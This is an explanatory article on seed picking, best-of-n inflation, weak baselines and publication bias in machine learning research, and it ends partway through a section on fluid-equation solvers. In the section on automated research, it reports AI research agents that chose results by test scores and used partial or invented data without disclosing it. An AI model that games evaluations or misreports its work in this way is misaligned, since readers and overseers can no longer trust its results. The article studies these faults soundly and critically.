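# Selective reporting, seed picking and publication bias in machine learning research

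## How a machine learning score is produced and how selection distorts it

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn skills from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Most papers in the field propose a new method and support it with a score on a benchmark, a standard test that many groups use. The score might be the share of photographs that a program labels correctly. This evidence is sound only if the reported scores are typical of the methods that produced them. Selective reporting, which means choosing which results to report by how favourable they are, makes the scores unrepresentative. A researcher might train the same program ten times and report only the best score, or spend weeks improving the new method and an afternoon on the old one. A researcher might also abandon the paper after finding that the new method is no better, which is called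 a negative result. Publication bias is the tendency of researchers to write up positive results, and of reviewers to accept them, more often than negative ones.

Writers on the subject often confuse evidence that scores vary with evidence that researchers select among them. Some studies measure how much scores vary from one training run to the next, while others look at what researchers do. If scores hardly varied, picking among runs would achieve little. Large variation lets researchers report better scores by picking, but it does not show that anyone did so.

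### One comparison, from training to the published table

Suppose a research group has a new method for classifying photographs and hopes to beat an existing method, called the baseline. The group needs labelled photographs in three parts: a training set from which the program learns, a validation set for choosing among versions of the program, and a test set held back to score the chosen version. Many benchmarks exist, so the group already has a choice about which to use.

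A hyperparameter is a setting chosen before training, such as the learning rate, which governs how far the program's internal numbers (its weights) move at each correction. Researchers try many settings and keep whichever does best on the validation set. The number they try, or the computing time they spend trying them, is the tuning budget, and a group doesn't have to give the baseline as large a budget as its own method. Melis and colleagues found in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (2018) that an older design, once properly tuned, beat newer ones that had supposedly overtaken it.

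A run is one complete training of a model, ending in a score. Every run is partly random, including in its starting weights and the order in which the examples arrive. The computer generates these random choices from a number called the random seed, so the same method usually gets a different score when it is run with a new seed. Seed picking is selective reporting among runs that differ only in their seed.

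How much scores vary between seeds depends on the task. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained an existing language model further to reason in Greek. Three runs that differed only in their seed scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. This 7.7-point range was larger than any effect they had measured from changing the data or training recipe. Before running this check, they had spent several weeks attributing their flat scores to a fault in the training data, and had built five more collections of text to fix it.

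Sources of randomness other than the seed also affect a score. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) varied one source of randomness at a time on five tasks. The random split of examples into training and test data caused the most variance. Starting weights generally caused less than half as much, and repeating the hyperparameter search caused about as much as starting weights. The paper then simulated a researcher who compares one run of each method and declares a winner if the gap reaches the size of a typical published improvement. Even without selecting results, this researcher announced a false improvement about 10% of the time and missed about 75% of the real ones.

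Finally, the group decides whether to write a paper at all and what to put in the results table. It chooses which runs to count, whether to print the best or the average, and which measure of success to use. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson et al., 2018) showed that the choice of runs alone can make one algorithm look like two different ones. The group may also add an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of the method to measure its contribution, and it can leave out ablations in which a prized component does nothing.

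### The arithmetic of best-of-n

Best-of-n means reporting the highest of n scores as if it were typical. If a single score falls below some value $x$ with probability $F(x)$, the highest of n independent scores falls below $x$ with probability $F(x)^n$, because all n scores must fall below it. For normally distributed scores, the highest score is on average above the mean by a number of standard deviations that depends only on n. For two runs, that number is $1/\sqrt{\pi}$, or about 0.56.

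Suppose a new method and a baseline are identical, each with a mean score of 50 and a standard deviation of 2. The authors run the new method n times and keep the best score, and run the baseline once.

| Runs of the new method | Expected excess, in standard deviations | Average reported score | Chance of beating one baseline run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50.0 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 51.1 | 2/3 |
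| 5 | 1.16 | 52.3 | 5/6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 53.1 | 10/11 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 53.7 | 20/21 |

With ten runs, the new method appears to be three points better and wins ten times in eleven. The win rates in the last column hold even if scores are not normally distributed. When the methods are equivalent, each of the eleven runs is equally likely to score highest, so the single baseline run does so once in eleven times. The inflation grows slowly with the number of runs; five runs produce three quarters as much as ten, so a researcher can mislead readers without a large computing budget.

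When the candidates differ in real quality as well as luck, part of the winner's lead is real. Statisticians call the rest, which comes from luck, the winner's curse. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, write the expected overstatement as $(1-h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_n$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, $\kappa_n$ is the number in the table's second column, and $h^2$ is the share of the variance that comes from real differences. If all the candidates are equally good, $h^2$ is zero and the whole lead disappears on fresh data.

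The same thing happens across a field, even when every group is honest. A result commonly counts as a success at the 5% level if a useless idea would produce one at least as good in no more than 5% of trials. If 20 groups each test the same useless idea once, the probability that none of them finds a success is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one false success is about 64%. If the unsuccessful groups move on without publishing, only false successes enter the published record. When authors run no significance test and count any higher score as a success, a useless idea succeeds half the time.

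Results that pass a filter of this kind are also too high on average. Hu and Tang consider a change that makes a system one point worse, measured with an error whose standard deviation is also one point. The change will look like an improvement about 16% of the time. In those cases the measurement overstates its effect by 1.53 points on average, so a loss of one point appears as a gain of about half a point.

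### When choosing the best is legitimate

Choosing the best of several versions is ordinary engineering, but it becomes a problem when a paper reports the same score that guided the choice. If researchers pick a run on validation data and then score it on the test set, the test score has no winner's curse, because the test data played no part in the choice. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) therefore argue in *The More You Automate, the Less You See* that researchers should use the test set only once, for the final evaluation. Using fresh data removes the bias, but the score can still be noisy. In Hu and Tang's experiments, 64 unused test items removed the average bias from a reported gain, but single estimates were still off by about 6 points.

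Readers also need to know whether a result was selected and from how many. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (2026) is a company report on AI agents that compete to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. To claim a record, an agent must train its recipe on eight seeds that it cannot change, and the average result must beat the required threshold by a margin that luck alone would produce about once in a thousand attempts. The company was less strict in its own comparison of the agents. For most of them, it launched at least three attempts and continued the best one after 24 hours if it looked promising. The company disclosed this selection, so readers can allow for it.

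Finally, the baseline must get the same treatment. In the example above, giving each method ten runs would bring the expected gap back to zero. But the comparison is fair only if the methods' scores vary by about the same amount. If the new method had a standard deviation of 4 instead of 2, with the same mean, its best of ten runs would average 56.2, against the baseline's 53.1.

In *We need to talk about random seeds*, Bethard (2022) classifies how language-processing researchers use seeds. Bethard considers it safe to try several seeds and keep the one that does best on validation data, to combine models from different seeds by voting, and to measure how sensitive a method is to its seed. The risky uses are fixing one seed for "replicability" and comparing two methods by varying only the seed. Other authors had recommended the second practice, but Bethard objects that seeds account for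 only a small part of the variation between versions of a method. Bouthillier and colleagues' results are consistent with this. With one set of hyperparameters, averaging any number of runs that differed only in starting weights was never more informative than averaging about two runs in which everything varied, including the tuning.

Among 85 articles published between 2015 and 2021, Bethard counted 48 with a risky use of random seeds, 24 of each kind. This is not a count of seed picking, because an author who fixes one seed in advance has selected nothing. Bethard criticizes that practice because it tends to understate what a method can do.

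### Selection that nobody intended

In *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, Picard (2021) trained a small image classifier with 10,000 different seeds to see how much luck could change its accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, accuracy ranged from 89.01% to 90.83%. Picard says the field would accept a difference of that size as grounds for publication at a very selective conference. Most scores were close to the mean, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points. By the arithmetic above, someone who picked the best of ten seeds would gain about a third of a point over the mean, and only someone who tried thousands would see the full range of nearly two points. On the much larger ImageNet collection, where Picard started from already trained models, accuracy varied by a little less than half a point across 50 seeds.

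Picard argues that ordinary trial and error amounts to scanning seeds, even though few researchers scan 10,000 of them on purpose. A researcher adjusts a hyperparameter, retrains, checks the score and adjusts something else. Even if none of the adjustments has an effect, each retraining is another draw from the same distribution of scores, and the researcher keeps the highest draw and credits the last adjustment. Reviewers, who are impressed by good scores, then choose among the more than 10,000 papers submitted to the major computer vision conferences each year. Picard infers that many results are overstated, but maintains that the methods do work. The scan measured how much scores vary between seeds, but the account of how researchers and reviewers select among those scores is a plausible conjecture.

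A lucky seed seems to produce a network that is little better than the others, although Picard thought that some seeds were intrinsically better. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, tested this by training 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10 and splitting the test set in half. After full-length training, the network that did best on one half was no better than average on the other, and the top quarter kept an advantage of only 0.02 points. Jordan estimates that the variance in true accuracy is about a twentieth of the variance in test scores. By Hu and Tang's formula, about 95% of a lucky seed's lead would then not reflect higher true accuracy.

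Jordan did find real differences between seeds where training was unstable, as with the larger version of the language model BERT, and where the test data differed in kind from the training data. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) examines a different measure, the share of inputs for which small disturbances provably will not change the program's answer. The correlation between a seed's results on two sets of test data was 96.3% on one dataset and 45.5% on another, compared with 3.1% in Jordan's work. Bethard's advice to tune the seed therefore makes sense only for some models. Even when a lucky seed produces a truly better program, the published comparison is still misleading, because the next user of the method should not expect the same result.

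Automated research lets researchers study trial and error under controlled conditions. Hu and Tang had language models rewrite their own instructions, score each rewrite on a small set of questions, and keep it if it beat the current version. After the first round, only 4 to 39% of the rewrites were real improvements, depending on the set-up, but the loops' own scores still showed progress. When 16 questions were used to select rewrites, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 held-out questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

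Luo and colleagues found a related fault in two systems that carry out whole research projects, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They gave each system five candidate experiments, then swapped the test scores so that the candidate with the best training and validation results had the worst test result. The AI Scientist v2 picked that candidate 82% of the time before the swap and 31.5% afterwards, while Agent Laboratory's rate fell from 78.5% to 43.5%. After the swap, The AI Scientist v2 chose the candidate with the worst validation results in 49% of trials, which it had never done before. Nobody had instructed either system to cheat, but their designers had given the step that chooses what to report access to the test scores.

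### Cherry-picking among other questionable practices

*Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* (Leech et al., 2024) lists 43 practices that fall short of fraud and sorts them into three families. Contamination means that information from the test data leaks into the making of the model. Cherry-picking means choosing runs, benchmarks, settings or baselines that make a method look better than it is. Misreporting means giving a misleading account of what the researchers did. The families can occur together. For example, the systems that Luo and colleagues examined favoured high test scores, and they also sometimes ran on a fraction of the data, or on data they had made up, and left this out of the finished paper.

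Leech and colleagues trace these practices to the strong incentive, for companies as much as for academics, to report the best score yet on some benchmark. Reviewers help maintain this incentive. Karl and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning*, argue that when reviewers over-reward better predictive performance, researchers who must publish regularly gradually move towards projects that are unlikely to produce a negative result. They conjecture that many interesting ideas are never tried. If they are right, some negative results are missing because no one ran the experiment. Contamination has a large literature of its own, so what follows deals with cherry-picking and unreported results.

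## Choosing favourable seeds, runs and model variants

Choosing the best of several runs improves reported results most when results vary widely between runs. An early warning about this came from research on deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible.

### One algorithm that looked like two

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated running robot, HalfCheetah, with an algorithm called TRPO (trust region policy optimization). They made ten runs that differed only in the random seed, split them into two groups of five, and averaged the learning curves in each group. The two averages were far apart, and a t-test gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016, where p is the probability of a gap at least this large if there is no true difference. A reader who saw the two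 curves labelled as different algorithms would have concluded that one was better.

The experiment proves that a false difference can occur with five seeds a side, but it doesn't show how often, because it tested only one of 126 possible splits. The paper's supplement says the split was random, so Henderson and colleagues did not search for the worst case. The p-value also needs careful interpretation, because they averaged the test across the whole training curve, and points along a curve are not independent. A run that is ahead after a million steps will usually still be ahead a little later, so counting each point as new evidence overstates the evidence for a difference. An ordinary t-test on ten final scores with t = −9.09 would have a p-value of about 0.00002, so the published t and p-value cannot both come from a single test of that kind.

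The supplement also contains direct evidence of selection, in a table of how many runs seven earlier papers had reported. Five papers reported between three and nine runs. The other two reported only their best runs, the "top-5" in a 2016 paper by Mnih and colleagues and the "top-2" or "top-3" in a 2017 paper by Wu and colleagues. Henderson and colleagues could list this selection because both groups had disclosed it, but the table cannot show how many others selected runs without saying so. It also cannot be used to estimate how common selection is in the field, because the seven papers were related work on similar algorithms and not a random sample.

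The table also leaves out how many runs the best ones came from, and the inflation depends on that number. With normally distributed scores, the average of the best five runs is about 0.74 standard deviations too high if they come from ten runs, and about 1.7 too high if they come from 50.

Authors can also choose a favourable metric, task or software implementation. Some earlier papers reported the maximum return (total reward) instead of the average. In one set of TRPO runs by Henderson and colleagues on HalfCheetah, the average return was 3,576 and the maximum was 5,197. The task can change which algorithm scores higher. The DDPG algorithm averaged 5,037 on HalfCheetah against 1,255 for TRPO, but on Hopper, a less stable simulated robot, TRPO led by 2,965 to 1,632. The choice of software can also decide a comparison. With the same network size, three public implementations of TRPO scored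 1,939, 834 and 205 on HalfCheetah.

### How many seeds a comparison needs

In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) also compared an algorithm with itself. They ran the same public implementation of DDPG on HalfCheetah under two names, "Algo1" and "Algo2", with five seeds each. Welch's t-test, which allows the two algorithms to have different variances, gave p = 0.031. A bootstrap interval, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the scores many times, ran from 259 to 1,564 points for the difference and so excluded zero. By the usual standards, both results showed that Algo1 was better. The paper then measured how often such errors happen.

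To estimate how often statistical tests find a false difference, Colas and colleagues took 42 runs of a single algorithm, repeatedly drew two groups from them at random, and tested for a difference. With five runs in each group, the bootstrap method found a false difference about 10% of the time, and Welch's test slightly more than 5% of the time. Even researchers who don't pick favourable seeds should therefore expect false differences at about these rates when they compare two equivalent algorithms with five seeds each.

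A significance test's stated false-positive rate applies only if the researcher tests once and reports whatever comes out. The test does not guard against false positives when the researcher has dropped the worst runs, because the calculation is valid only if the remaining runs are a fair sample. Dropping the worst runs also makes the scores look more consistent than they are, which lowers the p-value further.

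Using few seeds can also mean missing real differences. Colas and colleagues compared two versions of DDPG that explore in different ways. With five seeds each, the versions averaged 3,523 and 4,905, but the difference was not significant under Welch's test (p = 0.1). They calculated that the test had a 51% chance of missing a true difference that large with five seeds each, and a 19% chance with ten. When they ran ten seeds each, the p-value fell to 0.0037.

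This calculation requires an estimate of how much scores vary, and a handful of runs tends to underestimate it. In one of the paper's examples, a researcher who knows the true standard deviation would choose 17 seeds, while one who underestimates it by 40%, as can easily happen with five pilot runs, would choose seven. Colas and colleagues therefore recommend using more runs than the calculation prescribes, and they also advise a stricter threshold than 0.05. To measure the variation, they recommend at least 20 runs in the pilot study, whereas the highest number of runs in Henderson and colleagues' table is nine.

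### Seed noise in language models

The choice of seed also affects results outside reinforcement learning. Yuan and Zobel (2025), in *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks*, trained nine kinds of model with 100 seeds each. The tasks were to judge the sentiment of financial news, detect false political statements, and answer yes-or-no questions. Older statistical methods scored almost the same with every seed, but scores varied much more for transformers, the type of neural network behind modern language models. In eight of the 11 combinations of transformer and task, the standard deviation across seeds was above 0.075 in F1, a measure of classification quality that runs from 0 to 1 (the paper's abstract counts nine combinations). Published papers had claimed that one of these models beat another by 0.008, 0.0132 or 0.0173.

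Error bars computed by resampling the test data don't show how much results vary between seeds. Yuan and Zobel resampled the test data for one trained copy of the language model BERT and got an F1 of 0.96 on the sentiment task, with a standard deviation of 0.006. Over 100 seeds, BERT averaged 0.83. The small standard deviation was accurate for that copy but would have misled anyone who planned to train another.

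These figures may overstate the variation in a carefully tuned system. Yuan and Zobel used the same learning rate for every model on a task instead of tuning each one, and an unsuitable learning rate can make some runs fail outright. They reply that the objection would hold only if it were acceptable to choose a seed after seeing the results. This rebuts a defence of seed picking but does not address the learning rates. They also think it likely, though they did not measure it, that some researchers try seeds until one gives a good result and call this "fine tuning".

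Randomness also affects scores after training, because a language model usually picks each word of its answer partly at random, so the same trained model gets a different score each time it is tested. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, retested published models on mathematics problems with the same hardware and software throughout. One test was AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, each worth 3.3 points out of 100. The table gives averages and standard deviations over ten evaluation seeds for a small DeepSeek model and five models that other groups made by training it further with reinforcement learning.

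| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B (starting model) | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 ± 7.7 | 22.7 ± 5.6 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 ± 4.6 | 24.7 ± 6.5 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 |

The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests. In the retest, the best of the three models beat the starting model by 2.6 points on AIME 2024, which is less than one extra problem. Even averaged over ten runs, this difference has a standard error of about 2.9 points, so the gain could easily be luck.

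However, luck with seeds probably does not explain the original claim. Hochlehnert and colleagues list the Open-RS scores as averages over 32 attempts at each problem, which should have removed most of the noise. The testing conditions may explain the claim instead. When they ran one of the Open-RS models on five computer clusters, its AIME 2024 score varied by up to 8 points.

Some gains held up. DeepScaleR's lead of 8.3 points on AIME 2024 is more than three times its standard error, and it also led by 8 points on AIME 2025. Hochlehnert and colleagues were less convinced by FastCuRL, because they found that its gain did not carry over significantly to AIME 2025. That seems a little harsh, since its 4.7-point lead there is more than twice the standard error. Among larger models, Open Reasoner Zero beat the standard instruction-trained version of the same model on five of six tests. Supervised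 fine-tuning, in which a model learns from worked solutions written by a stronger model, held up best. OpenThinker, which was trained this way, scored 30.5 on AIME 2024, compared with 12.3 for the model it started from.

Repeating the evaluation does not show how the results would change if the developers trained the model again. *Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) repeated the training of a model on its own majority-vote answers. With the first seed, the model lost 0.55 problems for each one it gained, which looked better than a rival method. Two more seeds gave ratios of 1.53 and 1.33, which reversed the comparison.

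### Choosing among model variants on Chatbot Arena

A company that develops a language model usually has several versions, each tuned a little differently, and must decide which to release. Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, can help it decide. Visitors to the site type a request, read answers from two unnamed models, and vote for the better one. The operators convert the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which predicts how often one competitor beats another from the gap between their ratings. A 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of the time.

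Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, showed that some companies tested many model versions privately on Chatbot Arena and did not have to publish all the scores. They collected votes from the site between January and March 2025 and identified 27 private models from Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, and ten from Google. They found none from academic laboratories. Meta could have picked the best of its 27 models, but the researchers could not check whether it did because they could not see the private models' scores.

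Singh and colleagues estimated the gain from such a choice by simulating a company that draws versions at random from a range of quality and publishes the best. Their summary of findings reports a gain of about 100 points from ten versions, but the main text reports about 50 points from 20 versions. By the best-of-n arithmetic, the versions' scores would need a standard deviation of about 65 points to produce the first gain and about 27 to produce the second, so the two figures cannot come from the same simulation.

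The researchers also submitted real models to the leaderboard. Two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model from the company Cohere, scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclosed that their experience submitting models had prompted the study.

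LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, rejected the simulation in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, objecting that the result depended entirely on how much variation was assumed. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes each, and argued that even this shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive. It also noted that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlap. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the simulation mixes up two effects. A company may benefit from a lucky score, which is a distortion, or it may find a version that voters really prefer, which LMArena considers part of a benchmark's job.

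The real submissions suggest a figure between the two sides' estimates. Each copy of Aya-Vision-8B had a margin of error of about ±21 points. If this is a 95% interval, the standard deviation due to luck is about 11 points, and a 17-point gap between identical copies is unremarkable. With that much noise, the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 20 points too high. This is more than the operators' estimate of 11, presumably because the scores came from fewer votes, but far below 100.

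New votes would correct the part of the score that was due to luck, but they would not remove the advantage of having found the version that Arena voters like best, which a competitor that enters only one version lacks. In another of Singh and colleagues' simulations, a weaker family of models overtook a stronger one in this way. LMArena responds that any company may test as many versions as the system can handle, and that it had helped Cohere test nine models before release in 2025.

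The two sides also disagreed about whether the rules had been public. LMSYS (2024), which then ran the leaderboard, had published a policy in March 2024 that let companies test unreleased models anonymously. Singh and colleagues nevertheless called testing many versions in parallel an unstated policy. In its reply, LMArena promised to state explicitly that companies could test multiple versions, which suggests the earlier text had not made this clear. A later revision, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, includes this statement.

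Arena's current rules do more to correct for lucky scores than to limit how companies choose among private versions. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, companies may still test several versions and receive the results privately. If they then release a model, its score is preliminary until enough new votes come in. Under a policy that Arena last updated on April 30, 2026, a company with early access must also confirm in writing that the model it tested is identical to the one it will release. Arena removes the model if the public cannot use it within two weeks of the score's publication. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to go further by permanently publishing every private score and setting a strict public limit on private versions, for example three at a time.

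### Selection by automated research systems

Outsiders rarely see how a company or laboratory decides which results to publish, but they can observe how automated research systems make the same decision. When Luo and colleagues reversed the test scores of five candidate experiments, two of these systems became much less likely to pick the candidate with the best validation results.

Luo and colleagues changed only the test scores, so any consistent change in the systems' choices must have come from those scores. They took the five candidates from logs of the systems' own experiments, choosing ones that training, validation and test results all ranked in the same order. The task, in which a program must discover a hidden rule about sequences of coloured shapes, was invented, so the underlying language models could not have memorized the answers. Validation results still had some influence,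 since both systems still picked the candidate with the best validation results more often than the 20% expected from a random choice among five.

Luo and colleagues also looked for selection among benchmarks by offering each system 20 datasets at five levels of difficulty. When The AI Scientist v2 could see the best previous score on each dataset, 47% of its choices came from the easiest level, compared with 18% when it could not. It chose the datasets while planning, before it had any results of its own, so this is a preference for easy tests rather than selection by outcome. Agent Laboratory mostly took the first four datasets on the list, whatever they were. Neither system showed signs of choosing between two equally valid measures of success according to which made its results look better.

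The study covers two open-source systems and one artificial task, so other systems may behave differently. Because the scores were reversed, the candidate with the best validation results also did worst on the test, which is unusual. A careful scientist who saw this might reasonably suspect a fault in that candidate, although scientists should not look at test scores at that stage. Because the experiment ended with the choice of a candidate, it does not measure how much the selection would inflate the scores in a finished paper.

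Readers of the finished papers would have had little chance of noticing this. Luo and colleagues asked a language model to detect this and the other faults they had studied. It was right 51% of the time when given only the papers, which is close to chance, and 74% of the time when also given the systems' logs and code.

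## Weak baselines and missing negative results

Choosing favourable runs inflates a new method's lead over the baseline. Tuning the baseline less than the new method also inflates it, and authors can do this without discarding any results. Suppose two methods are equally good, and each one's scores across sensible hyperparameter settings are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 points. If a group tries 20 settings for its own method and five for the baseline, then compares the best score from each, the expected lead for its own method is about 1.4 points.

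Fresh test data would expose a lucky seed, but it will not remove a lead that came from tuning the new method more than the baseline. A good learning rate produces a better model, and that model will do well on any similar test. The group's mistake is to credit its new design with a gain that came from the search for settings. A longer search would have given the baseline the same gain.

A baseline can be weak without anyone intending it. Researchers tune their own method for months while developing it, and may then run the baseline with default settings. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimizers (the algorithms that adjust a network's weights during training), lists nine groups of settings that researchers should tune in AdamW, the standard optimizer for language models, before they claim to have beaten it. A comparison can also be unfair to the new optimizer, which may do badly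 with settings that suit AdamW.

### Three designs and one tuner

Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, tuned three language model designs equally thoroughly. All three were recurrent networks, which process a text one word at a time while keeping a memory of earlier words. The LSTM (long short-term memory) dated from 1997. The Recurrent Highway Network (RHN) and NAS, a design found by automated search, dated from 2016 and had better published scores than the LSTM.

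The scores are perplexities. A language model gives a probability to each word of a test text before seeing it, and its perplexity over N words is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

A model with a perplexity of 60 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 60 equally likely words, so lower perplexity is better.

Google's automatic tuner, Vizier, searched for good settings for each design. It adjusted the learning rate, the strength of several techniques that stop a network from memorizing its training text, and the division of the network's parameters (its adjustable numbers) between word representations and memory. Each search continued until the results seemed to stop improving, after about 1,500 trials for a four-layer LSTM. Melis and colleagues then ran the version with the best validation score on the test set.

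| Design | Earlier published score, Penn Treebank | Penn Treebank after tuning | Wikitext-2 after tuning | Enwik8 after tuning (bits per character) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 | 65.9 | 1.30 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 | 69.8 | 1.33 |
| RHN | 65.4 | 62.2 | 75.6 | 1.30 |

The tuned models in the Penn Treebank and Wikitext-2 columns have 24 million parameters, and the earlier published ones have 24 to 28 million. On Penn Treebank, a small collection of news text, tuning moved the LSTM from last place to first, while NAS stayed ahead of the RHN. The LSTM improved by 10.7 points, NAS by 4.3 and the RHN by 3.2. Melis and colleagues think the RHN improved least because its inventors had already tuned it more extensively, which they call "nearly unavoidable during model development". Even an LSTM with 10 million parameters scored 59.6, better than the 62.4 that NAS's inventors had published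 for a model with 54 million.

Melis and colleagues retrained the winning versions with new seeds to see how much luck had contributed. The seeds, together with rounding differences, produced variation equivalent to about 0.4 points of perplexity on Penn Treebank. The winning validation scores were about one standard deviation better than the average of the reruns. If all 1,500 settings had been equally good, luck alone would have put the best one more than three standard deviations ahead, so most of the tuner's gain was real. After allowing for the limited size of the test data, the team concluded that a gap of 1.0 points was robust.

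The LSTM's lead of 3.9 points over the RHN easily passes this threshold. Its lead of 1.4 over NAS also passes, but Melis and colleagues tried LSTMs with one, two and four layers and NAS with only one. The one-layer LSTM scored 59.5, 0.2 better than NAS. Some of the lead may therefore come from giving the LSTM more attempts, a small case of the imbalance that Melis and colleagues set out to remove. However, one-layer LSTMs beat NAS by more than 3 points at the smaller size and by 3.9 on Wikitext-2, so the results give no reason to think that NAS was the better design.

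On Enwik8, where models predict text one character at a time, the LSTM and the RHN tied and NAS was close behind. None matched the best published score of 1.27, probably because Melis and colleagues trained for only about a tenth as long as the RHN's inventors. They also admit they cannot rule out that their set-up favoured LSTMs. The gains came partly from better tuning and partly from techniques that early LSTMs lacked but all three designs used, such as sharing word representations between input and output. Without that sharing, the LSTM's score worsened from 58.3 to 63.2.

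### The same question for transformers

Claimed improvements to transformers, which have since replaced these recurrent models, have also shrunk in fairer comparisons. Earlier papers claimed that various optimizers trained language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. Wen, Hall and Ma (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, carefully tuned ten optimizers at four model sizes. The matrix-based optimizers were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models with 0.1 billion parameters but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion, so some of the gain was real. Wen and colleagues blame the inflated claims on both unequal tuning and poor evaluation, so their result does not isolate the effect of tuning.

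Changes to the transformer's design have fared worse. Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, tested many of them in one shared set-up and found that most did not meaningfully help. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, ran a similar test on 20 newer modifications. At 1.2 billion parameters, only two passed a significance test corrected for the number of comparisons, and one of them failed to train stably at 3 billion.

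Melis and colleagues treated designs equally by searching for the best settings for each, whereas Zhao and colleagues trained every version with the same recipe. A modification that needs its own learning rate could fail the second kind of test and still be useful. The results therefore show that most modifications do not work when added to an existing model without retuning, but they are weaker evidence that unequal tuning produced the original gains. Narang and colleagues suspected that the benefit depends on details of the software, because most of the variants that helped either came from the codebase they were using or were minor changes.

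### Gains without an identified source

Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, used Melis and colleagues' result as an example of a wider problem, the failure to identify the source of an improvement. Authors often propose several changes at once and skip the ablations that would show which of them mattered. Sometimes a single change produced the whole gain. Readers then believe they need all the changes, and the authors seem to have done more work than a careful group that tested each part.

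Lipton and Steinhardt suggest that strong results had made researchers complacent, that the field had grown faster than its supply of experienced reviewers, and that the press and investors rewarded the wrong things. They call these causes speculative. They also say that they have committed the same faults, do not offer a balanced view of the field, and preferred examples from established researchers, who could answer back. The essay therefore cannot show how common the faults were.

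Lipton and Steinhardt call ablation neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method. It isn't necessary because error analysis and robustness checks can also explain a result. One reason it may be insufficient is that two components can do the same job. Removing either one alone then changes nothing, and a reader might wrongly conclude that both are useless. Ablations can also take too long. A breakthrough paper on image classification combined several techniques without ablations, and later work found some of them unnecessary, but Lipton and Steinhardt concede that waiting for the tests might not have been worth the delay.

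Türkoğlu's audit, *The novelty exposed* (2026), gives some idea of how often developers run such tests. It covered a random sample of 40 reports on open-weight language models, and 28 of them contained a total of 73 claims that some part of the design or training was new.

| Evidence for the claimed novelty | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with and without the new part, all else equal | 19 | 26% |
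| Comparison in which other things also changed | 20 | 27% |
| No comparison | 34 | 47% |

Only four of the 40 reports tested every claim they made. Four of the 40 gave results from more than one training run or a spread across runs, and none of the 26 reports from 2024 onwards did. Cost is an obvious reason, because training a large model twice doubles the bill. Türkoğlu found no clear trend in the share of tested claims, partly because a single report can shift the share considerably. One report made nine of the 27 claims from 2025, all without a controlled test.

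Two language models read the reports and a third settled their disagreements. A program confirmed that every quoted passage existed, but no person had checked the models' judgements. The sample excludes models whose documentation links to no paper, which are probably the least well tested. An audit of finished reports also cannot show whether developers never ran a missing ablation or ran it and left it out because it showed no benefit.

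### Solving fluid equations with machine learning

McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, looked for weak baselines and missing results in one branch of computational physics. Partial differential equations describe how quantities such as the speed and pressure of a fluid change over space and time. Conventional programs solve them accurately but often slowly, and many researchers have trained neural networks to approximate the solutions faster. McGreivy and Hakim searched for every article up to April 2023 that used machine learning to solve such an equation and compared its speed with that of a conventional method. Of the 82 articles they found, 76 (93%) claimed to beat the conventional method, four reported doing worse, and two reported similar or mixed results.

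A baseline counted as weak if the comparison broke either of two rules:

- The two methods must have equal accuracy or equal running time. A conventional program can run much faster on a coarser grid, at the price of larger errors. Timing it at high accuracy against a less accurate network tells the reader little.
- The conventional method must be an efficient one for that equation. Some methods are orders of magnitude slower than the best available.

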